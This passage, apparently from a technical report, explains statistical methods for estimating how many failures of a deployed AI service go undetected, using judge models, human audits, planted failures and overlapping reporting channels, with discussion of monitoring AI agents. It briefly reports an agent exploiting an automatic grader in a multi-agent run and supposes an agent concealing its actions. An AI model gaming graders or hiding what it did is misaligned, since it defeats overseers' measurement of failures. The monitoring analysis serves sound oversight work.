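Solving for λ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

λ̂ = (g − F) / (S − F)

People estimate S and F by labeling a sample of interactions. The denominator, S − F, is a standard measure of judge quality called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags failures and acceptable interactions at the same rate. Since the formula divides by J, a poor judge magnifies every error in the numerator.

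Prediction-powered inference doesn't need S or F. It takes the judge's rate on all interactions and subtracts the amount by which the judge overstated the rate in a random sample that people reviewed. If people found t failures in n interactions and the judge flagged a share gₙ of the same interactions, the estimate is

λ̂ = g − (gₙ − t/n)

A tuned version, often called PPI++, puts a weight w on the judge's contribution:

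λ̂ = t/n + w(g − gₙ)

Setting w = 1 gives the untuned formula, and setting w = 0 leaves out the judge's labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) derive the best weight in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. When the judge labels far more interactions than people do, the best weight is close to the share of the judge's positives that are real failures, minus the share of its negatives that are real failures. The method therefore gives less weight to a judge whose positives are mostly false.

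The earlier estimator, μ̂ + m/n, is prediction-powered inference with w = 1 and confirmed reports in place of the judge's labels. A weight of 1 works well here because confirmed reports contain no false positives.

Chen and colleagues also proved how the methods rank by variance in large samples. Tuned prediction-powered inference has the lowest variance any standard estimator can achieve from these data, and maximum likelihood matches it. Untuned prediction-powered inference comes next, and Rogan–Gladen is last unless the judge is perfect. In simulations with 2,000 cases, tuning made the intervals 35–55% narrower. With a judge that was right 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the tuned ones.

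They then used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to judge which of two chatbot answers people had preferred, with human labels for a tenth of the comparisons. The tuned method's 90% intervals for a win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide and contained the true value about 90% of the time. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, so they covered most of the possible range from 0 to 1. For some pairs of models, intervals based on the judge's uncorrected labels never contained the true value.

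### What changes when failures are one in 100,000

The simulations used outcome rates of 10% to 90%, and the real win rates were close to 50%. The ranking of the methods comes from algebra that holds at any rate if the sample contains enough failures. The benefit of a judge does not carry over to other rates in the same way.

Suppose the company uses a judge to estimate the missed rate of 1 in 100,000, and the judge recognises 90% of missed failures. The table applies the variance formulas from Chen and colleagues to this case and shows how many human reviews each method needs for a given precision, as a multiple of the number needed without a judge. It assumes that the judge labels all the traffic and that people label a random sample.

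| Judge's false positive rate | Judge's positives that are real | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered inference | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 124 | 100 | 0.99 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% | 12 | 10 | 0.93 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 47% | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.57 |
| 1 in 1 million | 90% | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, a company using either untuned method would need at least 100 times as many human reviews as a company with no judge. Most of those reviews would go toward measuring F precisely enough to subtract it. Dobi and colleagues make the same point about Rogan–Gladen, which they use only when F is not negligible compared with the measured rate. The tuned version is safe because it gives a judge like this almost no weight, but for the same reason it saves only 1% of the reviews.

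*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) gives a variance formula that explains the last column. The judge's labels reduce the variance by a fraction equal to the square of their correlation with the truth. For rare failures, that fraction is roughly the judge's sensitivity multiplied by the share of its positives that are real, so a judge with 90% sensitivity reduces the variance by only about 0.9% if 1% of its positives are real.

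The same judge is much more useful as a risk score. If reviewers read a larger share of the interactions it flags than of the rest, the formula for stratified sampling gives about 300,000 reviews instead of 2.5 million, even with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. The earlier warning about finding no failures in low-risk traffic still applies.

The confidence intervals are also less trustworthy at low rates. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, tested several methods on 142,404 card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. The methods used labels for 2.5% of the transactions, and a random sample of that size would contain between five and six frauds on average. Nominal 95% intervals from prediction-powered inference contained the true rate 92% of the time, the same as intervals from random sampling without a model. Intervals from three methods that let the model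 choose which transactions to label contained it only 63%, 65% and 82% of the time.

Wu and colleagues suspect the cause was frauds that the model had confidently classified as legitimate. The model gave 39 of the 223 frauds a fraud probability below 1%, so these methods seldom selected them. A sample without any of them gives an estimate that is too low and an error bar that is too narrow. An AI company has reason to expect worse results, because fraud in these data was about 150 times as common as missed failures are in the running example.

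Intervals can also be too narrow for other reasons. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns against using the same labelled data to train a predictor and to correct it, because the predictor's errors then look smaller than they are. A company that rewrites its judge's prompt until the judge agrees with the audit sample needs fresh human labels for the correction. The standard formulas also treat every case as independent. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) analysed frames from broadcasts and found that ignoring the similarity between frames of the same broadcast produced intervals that contained the true value only 25–54% of the time.

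### Reusing a judge's old error rates

Human labels are expensive, so a company may want to measure S and F once and reuse them for every new model. The Rogan–Gladen formula allows this as long as the judge makes the same errors on every model's output. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what can happen when the judge's errors differ between models.

Fiedler compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Judge models read each model's reasoning, without its final answer, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. On the biology questions, Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. Fiedler measured the judges' error rates only on Qwen's answers and used them to correct the results for both models. The resulting Rogan–Gladen estimates put Gemma 33 points behind Qwen with one judge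 and 22 points behind with the other, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. The uncorrected labels put Gemma only 12 or 13 points behind, so the correction made the error worse.

The judges were much better at assessing Qwen's answers (J of 0.38 and 0.53) than Gemma's (0.09 and 0.18). Using separate judge error rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer but left intervals about 100 points wide or more. Tuned prediction-powered inference, which always used labels from both models, got the sign of the difference right but put Gemma about 14 points ahead, and three of its four intervals excluded the true difference.

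Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and checking whether it differs between them. Finding no clear difference doesn't prove that the same error rates can safely be reused for both models. On the mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied and the test showed no clear difference in J, but using shared error rates still put Gemma six to nine points behind.

These outcomes were common, with true accuracies of 72–77% in biology. Reuse is more dangerous when failures are rare. If the judge's false positive rate changes from F to F′, the Rogan–Gladen estimate shifts by about (F′ − F)/J. Suppose J is 0.9 and a new release's slightly different writing style raises the judge's false positive rate from 1.0 to 1.2 in 10,000. The company would count about 2,200 extra failures a month, more than twice the number it actually misses. To detect that change, people would have to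 check roughly 2 million acceptable interactions from each release.

Shen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own method, which limits the judge's error rates to ranges that the human labels support. The method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9%, or 30% when they also grouped cases by the judge's confidence, on datasets where errors were far more common than 1 in 100,000. But if the limits are wrong, the estimate stays biased no matter how much data the company collects. According to their formulas, at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a small error in F causes about 100,000 times as much bias as an equal error in S.

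### People who search for rare failures

The corrections above treat human labels as correct, but people get worse at spotting things they rarely see. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and they have found it among radiologists and airport baggage screeners.

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied people who sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous "blast" cells and others. They first reanalysed an experiment with university students. When 10% of the images showed blasts, the students missed 51% of the blasts on average. Majority votes among seven students missed even more, because voting makes a group's answer worse when most of its members are wrong.

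The researchers then ran a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Blasts made up 20% of the images that needed labels. Users also saw images with known answers, mixed in with the others, and got feedback on those. The researchers varied whether 20% or 50% of the feedback images showed blasts, and whether users gave a yes-or-no answer or a probability.

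When 20% of the feedback images showed blasts and people answered yes or no, individuals missed 35–40% of the blasts, and majority votes among nine people missed 28%. Raising the share to 50% reduced misses but increased false alarms. Asking for probabilities hardly changed the individual miss rate, but averaging nine people's probabilities led to fewer misses than taking a vote, presumably because the average kept the information in answers such as "40% likely".

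The lowest miss rate with 20% feedback came from adjusting the averages afterwards. The researchers converted each average probability to log-odds and applied

adjusted log-odds = a × (log-odds) + b

The researchers chose a and b so that the adjusted averages fitted the images with known answers. Before this adjustment, about three-quarters of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were really blasts, so the group had leaned too far towards "no". Afterwards, the group missed about 9% of blasts and raised false alarms on about 3% of the other images. The researchers had also adjusted each person's answers separately before averaging, but that step on its own raised individual misses to nearly 60%. They suggest that each person had seen too few images with known answers for a stable correction.

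"Rare" in these experiments means 10% or 20%. At one failure in 50,000 interactions, a reviewer who reads 500 a day will see one about every 100 working days. The experiments suggest that such a reviewer would overlook many failures, but they don't show how many. A false alarm rate of 3% would also be too high for an audit, since it would send 30,000 acceptable interactions per million to the experts. Balanced feedback may be the easiest remedy to copy, because a company can mix known failures into reviewers' work and leave those cases out of the estimate. Adjusting the averages would require many known failures like the ones reviewers overlook, and the company doesn't have them.

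### Asking more than one reviewer

Reviewing an item more than once helps if the reviewers make different mistakes. Dobi and colleagues compared single reviews with majority votes among three people on content that experts had already judged. In two policy areas, the majority votes caught about three percentage points more of the violations and wrongly flagged one to two points fewer of the acceptable items.

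If experts check every positive anyway, the company can send them every case that at least one reviewer flagged, which is usually better for an audit than a majority vote. Three independent reviewers who each recognise 49% of failures would together flag 87% of them under this rule, compared with 48% under majority voting. The experts would also have to check up to three times as many false positives as a single reviewer would produce.

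In the example with easy and hard failures, if each reviewer independently has a 30% chance of recognising any hard failure, three reviews would raise the share of hard failures recognised from 30% to 66%. The share of found failures that had been reported would fall from 0.56 to 0.46, closer to the true 0.40. If instead every reviewer recognises the same 30% of hard failures, extra reviews would find no more of them.

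Judge models seem to be closer to this second case. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* converts the average correlation between judges' errors, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For k = 10 judges built from smaller open models, ρ was 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. For the three leading judges from different providers, ρ was 0.56 and the equivalent was 1.4, so the second and third judges together added less than half an independent opinion. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites work by Kohli in which nine leading judges from seven model families amounted to about two independent votes. The problem may be getting worse, as *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

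*Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that mixing strong and weak judges made their errors more varied. Six leading judges were equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and adding five smaller judges raised this to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading judges. More effort may not help either, since the language models in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* shared the other judge's confident errors even at high effort.

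Disagreement between judges helps identify interactions that need a human check. As *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* points out, though, it can't reveal an error that all the judges make, so people still need to read a random sample of the interactions that every judge passed.

### Hiding the flags and agreeing on a definition

Reviewers should not know whether an interaction already has a flag or a complaint, because they will look harder for a problem if it does and may relax if it doesn't. Suppose the absence of flags leads reviewers to mark four of the audit's ten missed failures as fine. The company would estimate 600 missed failures a month instead of 1,000, and p̂ would rise from 0.5 to 0.63. To prevent this, the company can remove flags and risk scores from what reviewers and judge models see, and have other staff match the failures to reports once the labels are final.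 It can't hide everything, because annoyed users often complain in the conversation itself.

Reviewers also disagree about what counts as a failure, and more careful reading won't always resolve the disagreement. When Dobi and colleagues trace a disputed label to an ambiguous policy, they clarify the policy and the judge's instructions. An audit is especially sensitive to such ambiguity because triage staff apply the definition to reports and reviewers apply it to the audited interactions.

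Suppose triage staff confirm only clear failures, while reviewers also count borderline ones. The audit might contain 20 clear failures, 10 of which have confirmed reports, and 20 borderline failures with no confirmed reports. The estimate of p would be 0.25 instead of 0.5, even though everyone applied their own standard correctly. Triage staff may have dismissed complaints about some of the borderline failures, so the company can't correct the estimate by relabelling the audit alone.

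One solution is to have a single panel review the failures from the audit together with a random sample of confirmed and dismissed reports, without knowing which is which. The panel can mark each case as a clear failure, borderline or acceptable. The company can then calculate λ and p twice, first for clear failures only and then with borderline cases included, using the same definition for reports and audit each time. If the two values of p are far apart, a larger sample won't bring them together, and the company has to decide which failures it wants to count.

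## Planted failures and overlapping reports as substitutes for an audit

Reviewing a million interactions to find 20 failures is expensive. A company can estimate the detection probability p more cheaply by planting known failures and counting how many its routine channels report, or by comparing two of those channels to see how often they catch the same failures. Neither method needs a random sample, but both depend on assumptions that the company usually can't check without such a sample.

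### Planting known failures

Suppose staff write 20 interactions that contain failures, slip them into the month's traffic and later find that 10 of them led to reports. If t is the number planted and x the number reported, then

p̂ = x/t and λ̂ = z/(Np̂)

where z is the number of reports among the N real interactions, leaving out the planted cases. With 1,000 real reports, this gives 2,000 failures a month, the same answer as the audit. Stamey and colleagues call the planted cases a calibration sample and give the variance of the estimate, which can be written as

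Var(λ̂) = λ/(Np) + λ²(1 − p)/(pt)

The first term comes from chance variation in the reports and the second from uncertainty about p. Here the second is 50 times the first. The standard error is about 450 failures a month, compared with 320 for an audit that finds 20 real failures. For a large service, planting t failures gives about 1/p times the variance of an audit that finds t. Planted failures provide information only about p, while an audit also measures the missed rate directly.

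With few planted cases, the formula is too optimistic. Stamey and colleagues simulated both designs with a true rate of 20 per unit of area, and matched the number of planted cases to the number of real ones a thorough search would be expected to find. The table shows the mean squared error for their smallest samples (20 cases and a quick search of 2.5 units) and their largest (40 cases and 50 units).

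| Detection probability p | Planted cases, smallest samples | Reviewed random sample, smallest | Planted cases, largest samples | Reviewed random sample, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 102.10 | 14.33 | 22.58 | 6.16 |
| 0.7 | 23.64 | 10.00 | 5.48 | 3.28 |
| 0.9 | 11.64 | 7.14 | 1.64 | 1.35 |

The variance formula predicts only 50 for the worst case, 102.10. The estimate divides by p̂, which can be very small by chance. If p is 0.4 and only 4 of the 20 planted cases lead to reports instead of the expected 8, the estimated failure rate doubles. Stamey and colleagues therefore recommend a thorough search when p is small, but consider planted cases acceptable when p is fairly large, routine data are plentiful and a thorough search is hard to afford.

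An AI company could plant far more than 20 failures, though. Planting 1,000 would reduce the standard error to about 4.5%, whereas reviewers would have to read 50 million interactions to find 1,000 real failures. Sampling error would then be a minor problem compared with the possibility that planted failures are easier or harder to notice than real ones.

If routine channels report a share q of the planted failures, the estimated failure rate approaches λp/q as more cases are planted. Suppose the channels report half of the real failures but 80% of the planted ones, because staff wrote obvious examples. With 1,000 planted cases, the company would estimate 1,250 failures a month, with a 95% interval of about 1,160 to 1,340. It would believe that it misses 250 failures a month when it actually misses 1,000. Planting more cases would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate. If the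 planted cases were less likely to be reported than real ones, the company would overestimate its failures instead. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), from the AI policy research group GovAI, likewise says that planted cases are informative only if they resemble real ones.

Planted cases may also skip part of the reporting process. A transcript written by staff involves no real user, so it can test the classifier and the triage staff but can't show whether users would notice the failure or complain. To test that, the company would have to give real users bad answers on purpose.

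### Fake bombs at airports

Airports have planted threats for many years. A system called threat image projection adds an image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener spots it. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags.

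Screeners found 79% of the real items and a larger share of the planted images. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who detects 90% of planted images should not be expected to detect 90% of real threats. A gap of that size matters most when estimating how many items were missed. If a checkpoint caught 790 of 1,000 real items and its managers assumed a 90% detection rate, they would estimate 88 missed items instead of the actual 210.

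The planted images were still useful for comparing screeners. A screener whose hit rate on them was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding a real item. So a planted test can identify better performers even when it overstates overall performance.

The 79% depends on which tests the airport chose to run, so it isn't the detection rate for actual smugglers either. The odds of finding an item in the tests rated most complex were about an eighth of the odds in those rated least complex. An AI company that plants failures also has to choose a mix of easy and hard cases, and it doesn't know the mix among the real failures it misses.

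The hit rate on planted images also rose over the four years. Screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the images, since the airport was required to replace only some of them each year. Buser and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations. A company that reuses its planted failures would have the same problem, especially if engineers adjust the classifier until it catches them.

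Planted cases can be easier to catch than real ones even when they look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 83 screeners a set of 600 projected images from an airport. About one in six contained a visible flaw, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. According to their model, removing the misaligned images would raise the miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. The bag itself had a larger effect. The detection rate was about 10 percentage points lower when they left out simple bags, and a real attacker would probably choose a cluttered one. By analogy, a realistic wrong answer planted in a short, simple conversation may be much easier to catch than the same answer deep inside a long agent run.

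Staff may also realise that they are being tested. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, describes covert tests that local officials ran at American airports. When a contractor repeated the tests at 40 airports in 2015, screeners did worse than the earlier results had suggested, though the size of the gap is classified. Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. At 7 of the 10 airports that GAO contacted, officials had trouble finding testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise. At an AI company, triage staff who recognise a planted complaint will probably handle it more carefully than a real one.

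### Comparing two reporting channels

The second method uses only reports that the company already has. Suppose that in one month the classifier flagged 750 real failures, users complained about 400, and 150 were on both lists. The classifier therefore flagged 37.5% of the failures that users complained about. If it flagged the same share of all failures, the total is 750 / 0.375, or 2,000. The two lists together contain 1,000 of them.

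In general, let T be the total number of failures, and let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that the first and second channels catch a failure. The channels' counts are then about n₁ = Tp₁ and n₂ = Tp₂. If the channels catch failures independently, the overlap is about k = Tp₁p₂. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap leaves the total:

n₁n₂/k ≈ (Tp₁ × Tp₂)/(Tp₁p₂) = T

This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimator. The general method is called capture–recapture because ecologists developed it to count animals by catching, releasing and recatching them. A variant, the Chapman estimator, adds 1 to each count to reduce bias and subtracts 1 from the result. With the variance formula that Doerfler and colleagues give for it, the standard error in this example is about 114 failures, compared with about 320 for the audit of a million interactions. Capture–recapture would be both cheaper and more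 precise than that audit if its assumptions held.

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies such methods to deaths in the Gaza conflict, lists four assumptions behind the basic version: the population stays the same between captures; everyone has the same chance of capture, and that chance isn't close to zero; the captures are independent; and nobody makes mistakes when matching the lists.

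Failures of an AI system are unlikely to be equally easy to catch. Suppose 1,000 failures occur, half of them easy and half hard. Each channel catches 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, and for any given failure the two channels act independently. Each channel then catches 400 easy failures and 50 hard ones, or 450 in total. They share 320 easy failures and 5 hard ones, so k = 325 and the estimated total is

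450 × 450 / 325 = 623

| | Estimated | True |
|---|---|---|
| Total failures | 623 | 1,000 |
| Detection probability of each channel | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Share caught by at least one channel | 0.92 | 0.575 |
| Failures that both channels missed | 48 | 425 |

The standard error is only about 10 failures, so the company would be confident in a total that is far too low. The bias has the same source as reviewers' blind spots, because the two channels tend to catch the same failures. The problem is worse for failures that neither users nor the classifier can recognise, because the service could have another 1,000 of them and the estimate would stay at 623.

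Channels can also influence each other directly. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of studies that used French health records, found that the capture–recapture studies it covered all relied on a hospital database. The doctors who code diagnoses for this database often also notify the other registers, so a case in one source is more likely to be in another, and the estimated total is too low. An AI company would have the same problem if its staff reran the classifier on every conversation a user complained about.

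The estimate can also be too high if a flag stops a response from reaching the user, who then can't complain about it. In the example with 2,000 failures, suppose the company blocks half of the 750 flagged responses. Users still complain about a fifth of the failures they see, which now makes 325 complaints, 75 of them about flagged failures. The estimate rises to 750 × 325 / 75 = 3,250. Poor matching also raises the estimate. If staff fail to link 50 of the original 150 failures that were both flagged and complained about, it goes from 2,000 to 3,000.

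With only two lists, an analyst can't detect any of this, because the three counts are just enough to determine T, p₁ and p₂ and leave nothing to test the assumption of independence. The French review therefore recommends at least three sources, though only one of the studies it found used three. With a third list, such as staff escalations, an analyst can allow for dependence between pairs of lists but must still assume no further interaction among all three. That assumption may also be wrong if all three channels miss the same hard failures.

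An analyst can at least show how much the answer depends on independence. Let the odds ratio ξ be the odds of a complaint for a flagged failure divided by the odds for an unflagged one. The number of failures missed by both channels is then

ξ × (flagged only × complaint only) / both

In the first example, the number of missed failures is ξ × 600 × 250 / 150, or 1,000ξ. Under independence ξ is 1, so there are 1,000 missed failures, but if ξ is 3 there are 3,000. In the example with easy and hard failures, the correct value of ξ is almost 9. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) varies a similar odds ratio in an estimate of casualties. A small positive dependence hardly changed the result, while a strong one raised it considerably, though still within a factor of ten. The company would have to choose a plausible range for ξ by judgment, much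 as it would choose a prior for p.

According to GovAI, OpenAI has made a comparison of this kind and says that the monitor it uses on its internal AI agents flagged everything that employees had independently flagged. In the formula, k would equal n₂, so the estimated total would equal n₁, which would mean that the monitor had missed nothing. GovAI objects that this shows little if employees notice only obvious cases. In that case, a monitor that caught every easy failure and no hard ones would get the same perfect score.

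### Learning from duplicate reports

When several people can report the same problem, the number of repeat reports shows how readily people report it. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, used this idea to study how quickly New York residents report damaged or dangerous street trees. The city doesn't know when a branch broke, and it doesn't know about broken branches that nobody reported. But once someone reports a problem, the city knows it exists and can count further reports until an inspector comes.

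The simplest estimate of the reporting rate is the number of repeat reports divided by the total time the problems stay open after their first report. If 100 problems each stay open for 10 days after the first report and get 50 more reports between them, the rate is 50/1,000, or one report per problem every 20 days. The estimate leaves out first reports because the city knows only about problems that have at least one, so counting them would make the rate too high. If reports arrive at a constant rate r, the average wait for the first report is 1/r, and the chance that a problem lasting d days gets no report is e^(−rd).

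Liu and colleagues fitted a more detailed model to about 82,000 tree problems. They estimated that a typical hazardous tree goes unreported for 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For problems with roots, sewers or pavements, the delay is about 111 days in Manhattan and 221 days in Queens. At these rates, almost every hazardous tree in Queens would be reported within 30 days, but 87% of the root, sewer and pavement problems there would not. They also found large differences between neighbourhoods in Chicago, using more than 900,000 requests.

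The researchers checked the model using a tropical storm that hit New York in August 2020, because most of the damage reported afterwards must have happened at about the same time. They sorted the damaged trees into 30 groups by predicted delay. The groups' average predicted and actual delays had a correlation of 0.88, but for individual trees the correlation was only 0.20. The check also included only damage reported within ten days, so it couldn't show whether the model was right about problems that nobody reported.

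The method assumes that people report independently, at a rate that stays constant while the problem lasts, and that the city records which reports are duplicates. Even for street trees, the data didn't fit the simplest version well. The model had to treat about two-thirds of the problems as unable to get a second report, perhaps because they were personal requests or because officials had marked the tree as already reported.

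Liu and colleagues say that the method suits public problems such as potholes but doesn't easily handle private ones such as bed bugs in a flat. Most chatbot failures are private because only one user sees the conversation. Liu and colleagues also suggest using the method for software bugs, and an AI company could apply it to a fault that many users meet separately, such as a broken tool or a wrong answer shown to everyone who searches for the same thing. The company would learn how quickly users report such faults, but not λ, which counts failed interactions, or how often users report failures that only they can see.

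### Using these methods alongside an audit

The two-list formula is much safer when one list comes from a random audit because, as Doerfler and colleagues explain, a random sample drawn without regard to the reports is independent of them by design. The company can also merge flags, complaints and escalations into a single list, so that any dependence among them no longer matters. With 1,000 reports, 20 failures found by reviewers and 10 on both lists, the formula gives 1,000 × 20 / 10 = 2,000, as before.

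But the formula doesn't use the known share of interactions that the company reviewed. In the Atlanta cancer data, Doerfler and colleagues got a 95% interval of 120 to 263 recurrences from the Chapman estimator and 113 to 206 from the random sample alone. Combining the reports with the known sampling rate gave 130 to 204. The audit estimator described earlier uses the sampling rate, so it should supply the main estimate.

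The two-list formula is still worth calculating as a check on the reviewers. In the earlier case where reviewers recognised 62.5% of every kind of failure, it would on average give the correct total of 2,500 failures, while the audit estimator would give about 1,940. The company would need to find far more than 20 failures to distinguish this gap from chance. The two estimates can also agree closely when reviewing is poor. In the earlier example where reviewers mostly missed the hard failures, they would be 1,800 and 1,690, although the true total was 2,500.

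Lyles and colleagues recommend drawing the random sample after voluntary testing has closed, so that being selected doesn't affect who comes forward. An AI company can do the same by waiting until the month's reports are in before it picks the interactions to review.

Comparing flags with complaints takes little work, so the company can do it every month. If both channels are more likely to catch the same easy-to-spot failures, and the company has ruled out blocked responses and poor matching, the resulting estimate is a rough lower limit on the total number of failures. Suppose the company has decided to withdraw the model if it fails more than 2,500 times a month. An estimate well above 2,500 would justify withdrawing it without waiting for an audit, but an estimate below 2,500 would not show that the model is safe enough to keep.

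Planted failures are most useful between audits. If the classifier and triage staff caught 80% of them in January and 60% in March, something in the reporting process has probably got worse, even if neither figure is close to p. The company could also calibrate the planted test against an audit. If the January audit put p at 0.5, real failures were 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, times as likely to lead to a report as planted ones, which suggests a p of about 0.38 in March. This works only while the ratio stays the same, and the ratio will change if staff learn to recognise the planted cases or if users become more or less willing to complain.

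## Failure types, repeated failures and late reports

The methods so far estimate one detection probability, p, for the whole service. That is enough to estimate the total number of failures, but using it to estimate the number of severe failures can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose that in one month the service has 900 mild failures, 80% of them reported, and 100 severe ones, 20% of them reported. A large audit would estimate p at 0.74. Dividing each type's reports by 0.74 gives the last column of this table.

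| | Failures | Share reported | Reports | Reports divided by 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 900 | 80% | 720 | 973 |
| Severe | 100 | 20% | 20 | 27 |
| All | 1,000 | 74% | 740 | 1,000 |

The estimated total is right, but the company would believe it had 27 severe failures when it had 100. If the mix of failures changes, the estimated total will be wrong too. Suppose severe failures triple to 300 the next month and nothing else changes. The company gets 780 reports, only 40 more than before, and estimates 1,054 failures instead of 1,200.

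### Whether severe failures are easier to catch

People have more reason to report serious harm than a nuisance. *Method for recovering data on unreported low-severity crashes* (2025) cites an estimate that 60% of car crashes that only damage property go unreported. It puts the share at 77% for rear-end collisions, which often go unreported because owners ignore a dented bumper or have it repaired privately. In New York, Liu and colleagues found that residents reported hazardous trees at about 3.3 times the rate of illegally damaged ones. Reporting rules can also favor serious cases. German drug companies have long had to report serious reactions within 15 days, but have had a regular duty to report other reactions only since 2017. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* suggests that preferential reporting of serious reactions may partly explain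 why 74% of the reports it studied were classified as serious.

But many severe events go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, reached the national reporting programme.

American hospitals offer a closer parallel to an AI audit. The inspector general of the US health department checked whether hospitals' own systems had captured harm events that it had already identified among Medicare patients. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, the systems missed 49% of the 266 events, and hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary ones. Staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient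 Harm Events*, the inspector general's own summary, attributes many of the misses to narrow definitions.

Severe AI failures won't necessarily be reported. If an agent deletes a customer's database, the customer will probably complain within hours, but a user who gets help with a crime has no reason to complain. Sharma and colleagues found a similar contrast in their feedback data. Conversations were rated above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but far below average when users had acted against their own values, often with signs of regret. When agents work with each other, there may be no user to notice a failure. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes unwanted behaviour spreading through a swarm of agents, and mentions no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop it.

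Detection also depends on the user and the task. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, call a failure invisible if the user gives no overt sign of a problem. They found that visible failures were most over-represented in software development, where users can often spot mistakes. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) applied the same idea to users with different levels of skill. The least fluent users had failures in 24% of conversations, and 85.6% of those failures were invisible. The most fluent had failures in 64% of conversations, and 22.1% of those were invisible. A company that counted only the failures users reacted to would find them in about 3% of the least fluent users' conversations and 50% of the most fluent users'. It would conclude that the most fluent users had failures 14 times as often, when the true ratio was 2.7.

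### Estimating p for each type

To estimate p separately for each type, reviewers have to find about 25 missed failures of each. In the example, the service misses 180 mild and 80 severe failures a month, so finding 25 takes about 14 million reviews for mild failures and 31 million for severe ones. An audit of 1 million interactions has a 45% chance of finding no missed severe failures. It helps to review more of the traffic where severe harm is possible, such as agent runs with permission to delete data.

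A hierarchical model lets rare types borrow information from common ones. For type k, it might assume

ln[pₖ/(1 − pₖ)] = β + γₖ

where β is the average log-odds of detection and each γₖ comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Stoner and colleagues used a term like γₖ to let reporting vary between Brazilian regions and years for reasons missing from their data. If σ is small, the model pulls every type's estimate strongly towards the average, and it pulls hardest on types with few audited failures.

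A simpler version with a beta prior shows how this can affect the estimate. Suppose reviewers find ten severe failures, two of them with reports, so the raw estimate of p is 0.2. If the company gives the overall average of 0.74 the weight of ten more failures, the estimate becomes (2 + 7.4)/(10 + 10) = 0.47, and the 20 severe reports imply 43 severe failures. If the average gets the weight of only two failures, the estimate is 0.29 and the implied number is 69, still below the true number of 100. With a dozen types, the model could estimate from the data how much types differ, but with two it mostly can't, so the result depends on what the analyst assumes about that difference.

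The assumption matters most for catastrophic failures that nobody has yet seen. The model has to assume that they are discovered in much the same way as wrong dates and broken links, which is hard to defend if, for example, an agent conceals what it did. Reporting an upper limit on the number of such failures would be better than giving a p for them. If an audit of 1 million interactions finds none, the rule of three puts that limit at about 300 a month.

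### One fault, many failures

A single fault can cause many failures in a short time. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes DeepMind's account of 100 agents working together on 71 open mathematics problems. One agent found a way to exploit the automatic grader, and the trick spread through a shared library. Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" the 34 remaining problems. An auditor could count this as one failure or as 34.

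Either unit can work, but the reports and the audit have to use the same one. Suppose a broken tool spoils 5,000 interactions, one user complains and staff open one ticket. A 1% audit would contain about 50 of the spoiled interactions. If staff match all 50 to the ticket but count the ticket as a single report, then x is 50, m is 0 and z is at most 1. The company would estimate about 50 failures instead of 5,000.

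If auditors count each interaction separately, only the one the user complained about has a report, so p for this fault is 1 in 5,000. If staff routinely search the logs for every interaction a known fault has affected, all 5,000 count as reported, whether or not they are in the sample.

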